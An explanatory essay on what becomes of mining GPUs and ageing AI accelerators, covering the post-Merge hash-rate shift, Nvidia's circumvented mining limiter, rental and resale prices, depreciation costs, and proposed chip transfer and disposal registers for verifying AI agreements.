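Miners earn coins by trying numbers until they find one that produces a hash below a set threshold. Bitcoin miners use ASICs filled with copies of a circuit for one hash function. Ethereum miners mostly used GPUs, because each guess needed a lot of data from memory. *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (Xing, 2025) describes how the chip hashes its guess, then does 64 rounds of looking up part of a table of about 4 gigabytes and mixing it with the result so far. These lookups made fast memory more important than fast arithmetic.

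On 15 September 2022, in the Merge, Ethereum replaced mining with a system that relies on people who deposit coins. *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues, 2023) tracked where the computing power went. Other coins use different algorithms, so the researchers used the speeds of 12 common GPUs to convert each network's activity into its Ethereum equivalent. Ethereum's miners had been making about 874 trillion guesses a second. Around the day of the Merge, 20 other coins gained at least 358 trillion, or 41% of Ethereum's total. More than five months later, at least 12% of that total was still mining other coins, although each guess earned only about an eighth as much as before.

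Some owners kept mining because they hoped prices would rise, or because they wanted the heat. Others sold their cards, and TechPowerUp reports that these flooded the used market. Two large mining companies, Hut 8 and HIVE, moved their GPUs to AI and scientific computing, though both reported major losses. The mining data can't show how many of the remaining GPUs went to gamers or AI companies and how many were scrapped.

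A Bitcoin ASIC has far fewer uses. It can mine Bitcoin and a few smaller coins that use the same hash function. It has no circuits for multiplying matrices, so a mining company that wants to do AI work has to buy other chips.

It can put them on its existing site, though, and a site with a large power connection is valuable. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, had contracts for 4.2 gigawatts of power in mid-2026 but only 1.5 gigawatts in operation, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. Iren, which started as a Bitcoin miner, now supplies AI computing to Microsoft. Sites also outlast several generations of chips. ServerNews' *Microsoft увеличила срок службы ЦОД до 25 лет* reports that Microsoft now expects its data centres to last 25 years instead of 15.

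### Nvidia's mining limiter

While Ethereum mining was still profitable, miners bought so many gaming GPUs that gamers struggled to find any. In 2021 Nvidia responded with "lite hash rate" versions of its gaming cards. *NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate GPU Performance* (George, 2021) explains that Nvidia intended these cards to mine Ethereum about 50% more slowly but to run games and other applications at full speed. A limiter came on when the card ran mining software.

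The limiter did not work for long. Nvidia accidentally released drivers (the software that operates the GPU) without it, and miners copied them before the company could withdraw them. Some mining programs also got around the limiter. TechPowerUp attributes the later fall in GPU prices to the crash in cryptocurrencies and the Merge, not to the limiter.

After the Merge, Nvidia released drivers that no longer activated the limiter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Allegedly Restores Mining Performance On GeForce RTX 30 LHR GPUs*. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* reports that users found their cards returned to full mining speed.

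Nvidia also sold GPUs made only for mining, under the name CMP. They had no display outputs, and Nvidia reduced their performance at other work. Xing estimates from Nvidia's revenue that it sold roughly 460,000 to 640,000 of them, and thinks the real number is higher. After the Merge, gamers couldn't use them, and many became electronic waste.

Xing tested whether one card, the CMP 170HX, could do AI work. Changing the software made its 32-bit arithmetic more than 15 times as fast and more than tripled its speed at running language models in some number formats. The card has only 8 GB of memory, but it reads that memory at almost 1.5 terabytes per second, nearly half the speed of an H100. An 8-billion-weight model compressed to 4 bits per weight takes 4 GB, so it would fit. Training the same model in the usual way would take at least 16 of these cards.

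Users got around Nvidia's restrictions on both mining with gaming cards and running AI on mining cards. This suggests that a similar limiter might not block training on a programmable chip. But Nvidia was restricting cards in private homes and had no inspectors or legal penalties. A regulator with access to a few large data centres would be more likely to notice that somebody had changed the software.

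### Older GPUs in data centres

Demand for data-centre GPUs seldom disappears as suddenly as demand for mining GPUs did. Thousands of chips work in step during a training run, so one slow GPU can delay the rest. An older GPU doing inference can serve users without holding up other chips. Owners therefore tend to move older GPUs from training to inference, and later to batch work that nobody is waiting for, such as processing documents overnight. Shanghai Metals Market, which tracks computing prices in China, says the A100, once a mainstream training GPU, is now in steady demand for inference and for small and medium training runs.

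This sequence supports high prices for old chips only if enough people want them. In *AI Chip Lifespans* (CITP Blog, 2025), Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University doubted that enough people would. A company that buys a used H100 also needs power, cooling and a network, so the likely buyers are mostly the same companies that have old chips to sell. Nvidia also releases a better chip about once a year. Rental prices at the time seemed to support him. An H100 had once cost over $8 an hour to rent, but by December 2025 the data company Silicon Data put the hourly price at $2.10, and that of an A100 at $1.35.

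Prices then rose, and Silicon Data had the H100 close to $3 an hour by August 2026, according to the Russian news report *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026). Estimates of the increase vary. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites Ornn Data figures showing B200 rents up 120% since January, while Silicon Data's figures in 聯合新聞網's *不折舊還愈用愈值錢！輝達B200 GPU目前殘值竟比原價高58%* show a rise of only about 30%, to $5.73. In October, the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions but was advertised at $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

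Resale prices were also high. *Доходность выше, чем у Bitcoin. ИИ-ускорители Nvidia B200 сейчас продаются дороже* (2026) reports that in September a B200 sold for 58% more than at its launch. The H100 had lost less than half its original price in four years, and the A100, launched in 2020, still sold for about a quarter of its original price.

Older data centers help keep old GPUs in use. A server with eight A100s draws at most 6.5 kilowatts, and air can cool it. A rack of Nvidia's GB200 or GB300 systems draws 120 to 140 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling, while many older halls supply only about 20 kilowatts per rack. An owner who can't afford to rebuild such a hall may as well keep renting out the A100s. CoreWeave has signed an A100 contract that runs into 2029.

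Kshirsagar's strongest argument is that the owner of a site short of power could earn more by using that power for newer chips. An H100 that draws about 1.25 kilowatts and rents for $2.74 an hour earns about $2.19 per kilowatt-hour, while a Blackwell GPU that draws 1.7 kilowatts and rents for $5.73 an hour earns about $3.40. That is a good reason to replace H100s if the extra income covers the new chips and any rebuilding. Electricity alone is unlikely to make an H100 too expensive to run, because at an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour it costs 12.5 cents an hour, a small part of the rent.

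Newer chips can have a much bigger advantage in long conversations. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that one GB300 can do eight times as much inference as an H200 when an AI agent works with 262,000 tokens of earlier text. In a test with a real model, the GB300 achieved about half its predicted output. Epoch expects the next generation to improve on the GB300 by a factor of about 2.2, so the GB300 may lose value more slowly than the H200.

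The high prices of 2026 are therefore good evidence that old GPUs can remain useful, but weaker evidence that they would remain useful in a glut. Prices for newer chips may already have started to fall. Trading Center's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis* relays a report that rental prices for the B300 and GB300 fell 10% in November. In Multiplayer.it's *Le GPU non perdono valore*, Nvidia's Jensen Huang says GPUs probably last eight years, not the four people had assumed, but he has an obvious interest in buyers believing this.

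### What a short life costs

Companies spread the cost of a chip over the number of years they expect to use it, which accountants call depreciation. Large technology companies mostly use five or six years for AI chips. The investor Michael Burry thinks this is too long, and estimates that it will understate their costs by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, is not persuaded that the companies' estimates are unreasonable.

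The choice of how long to depreciate servers makes a large difference to reported profits. Meta extended the estimated life of most of its servers to 5.5 years in January 2025, which reduced its depreciation for that year by $2.92 billion, according to Feeley (2026), in *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*. Amazon shortened its estimate. Rajgopal (2026) points out in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that old chips that still work don't prove that the accounting is right.

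The real yearly cost of a chip, leaving out electricity and interest, is

yearly cost = (purchase price − resale value) / years of use

The table applies this to a GPU that costs $30,000 and an in-house chip that costs $12,000, both with no resale value.

| Years of use | $30,000 GPU | $12,000 in-house chip |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | $5,000 | $2,000 |
| 4 | $7,500 | $3,000 |
| 3 | $10,000 | $4,000 |
| 2 | $15,000 | $6,000 |

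Halving a chip's life doubles its yearly cost, which is also why the break-even volume for a custom chip rises so quickly when its life is short. But if the owner resells the GPU for half its purchase price after four years, it costs $3,750 a year, the same as a GPU that lasts eight years and then has no value. An in-house chip that lasts three years and can't be resold costs $4,000 a year, even though it was 60% cheaper to buy.

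The example shows how a second-hand market can offset much of Nvidia's higher price. It doesn't mean Google should buy GPUs, because its Ironwood TPU has more than twice the rated performance of an H100, and Google could keep it for longer than three years.

### In-house chips, hardwired chips and FPGAs

Rajgopal notes that specialised equipment can sell for far less than it is worth to its owner, because nobody else needs it. In-house chips such as Google's TPUs fit this description. A buyer of used TPUs would need Google's compiler to prepare programs for them, suitable host computers, and the links between the chips. If Google stopped updating the software for an old generation, the chips would still work but might not run new models. A used H100 has many potential buyers, who already have software that runs on it.

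If Google can find other work for old TPUs in its own data centres, it doesn't need a buyer for them. Finding that work is easier for a company that runs many kinds of AI than for one with a single product. A second-hand market could also develop if outside customers start to buy TPUs in large numbers, but it would still depend on Google's software.

A hardwired chip becomes obsolete when its model does. Taalas's HC1, for example, will have no use once nobody wants Llama 3.1 8B, though adapters can delay that by making the model better at a particular task.

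A hardwired card can still be worth buying if it is cheap enough. A card that cost $6,000 and lasted one year would cost the same per year as a $30,000 GPU that lasted five years and then had no resale value. If the card did more work per year, it would be the better purchase, although the buyer would scrap five cards over five years instead of one GPU. The servers and power supplies around the cards might be reusable.

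An FPGA is easier to reuse than a custom chip, because its owner can load a newer neural-network circuit or one for something unrelated to AI. But someone has to design the new circuit, and it has to fit the chip's logic blocks and memory. An old FPGA is also likely to be slower than a new one.

### Transfer and disposal records

Reuse saves money and delays electronic waste, but it makes chips harder to track. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes locating every AI chip on a starting date and then monitoring it, for example with cameras that show whether declared chips leave a data centre. Cameras can show servers leaving, but not who will use them next. A register that records only the first owner would soon be out of date.

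Shanghai Metals Market's *A100 80G used complete system quoted at 1.16 million* reports that a seller in China offered two used A100 servers for 1.16 million yuan each, without a warranty. The United States restricted exports of the A100 to China in 2022, two years after its launch, so the servers could have arrived legally before the restrictions or illegally afterwards. Without a record of earlier sales, an inspector might not be able to tell which. Xing's research was also explicitly meant to find out whether old mining GPUs could ease shortages caused by export controls.

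A useful transfer record would include the chip's serial number, seller, buyer, date of transfer and new location. Both parties should file it, so that a sale reported by only one would stand out. A timed location check could help confirm that the chip had reached roughly the right place. Recording every resale of a gaming GPU would be impractical, so a regulator would do better to start with data-centre accelerators.

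An owner can move a GPU from training to inference and back without selling it or changing anything an inspector can see. A register should therefore record what a GPU could do rather than what it is used for, and the regulator should check its current use separately. For an HC1, the register could record the base model.

Disposal records matter because an operator could report that chips had broken and then keep using them in secret. If an operator with 100,000 chips falsely reported that 2% failed each year, it could hide about 5,000 working chips in two and a half years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that groups of around this size might together carry out a large training run. Even an honest report can become wrong if a refurbisher repairs a chip that its previous owner had given up on. Shanghai Metals Market says that the A100s on sale are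 mostly refurbished.

Company accounts cannot replace these records, because a fully depreciated chip has little or no book value but may still be running. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, expects to keep using such GPUs for a while. A regulator should remove a chip from the register only after an inspector has seen it destroyed or a licensed recycler has confirmed its serial number and destruction.

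Old mining sites need records too, because a Bitcoin miner can replace its ASICs with AI accelerators without requesting a new power connection, and the site's total electricity use may hardly change. A regulator who looks only for new buildings that use a lot of power would miss the conversion, but delivery records for the accelerators would show it.
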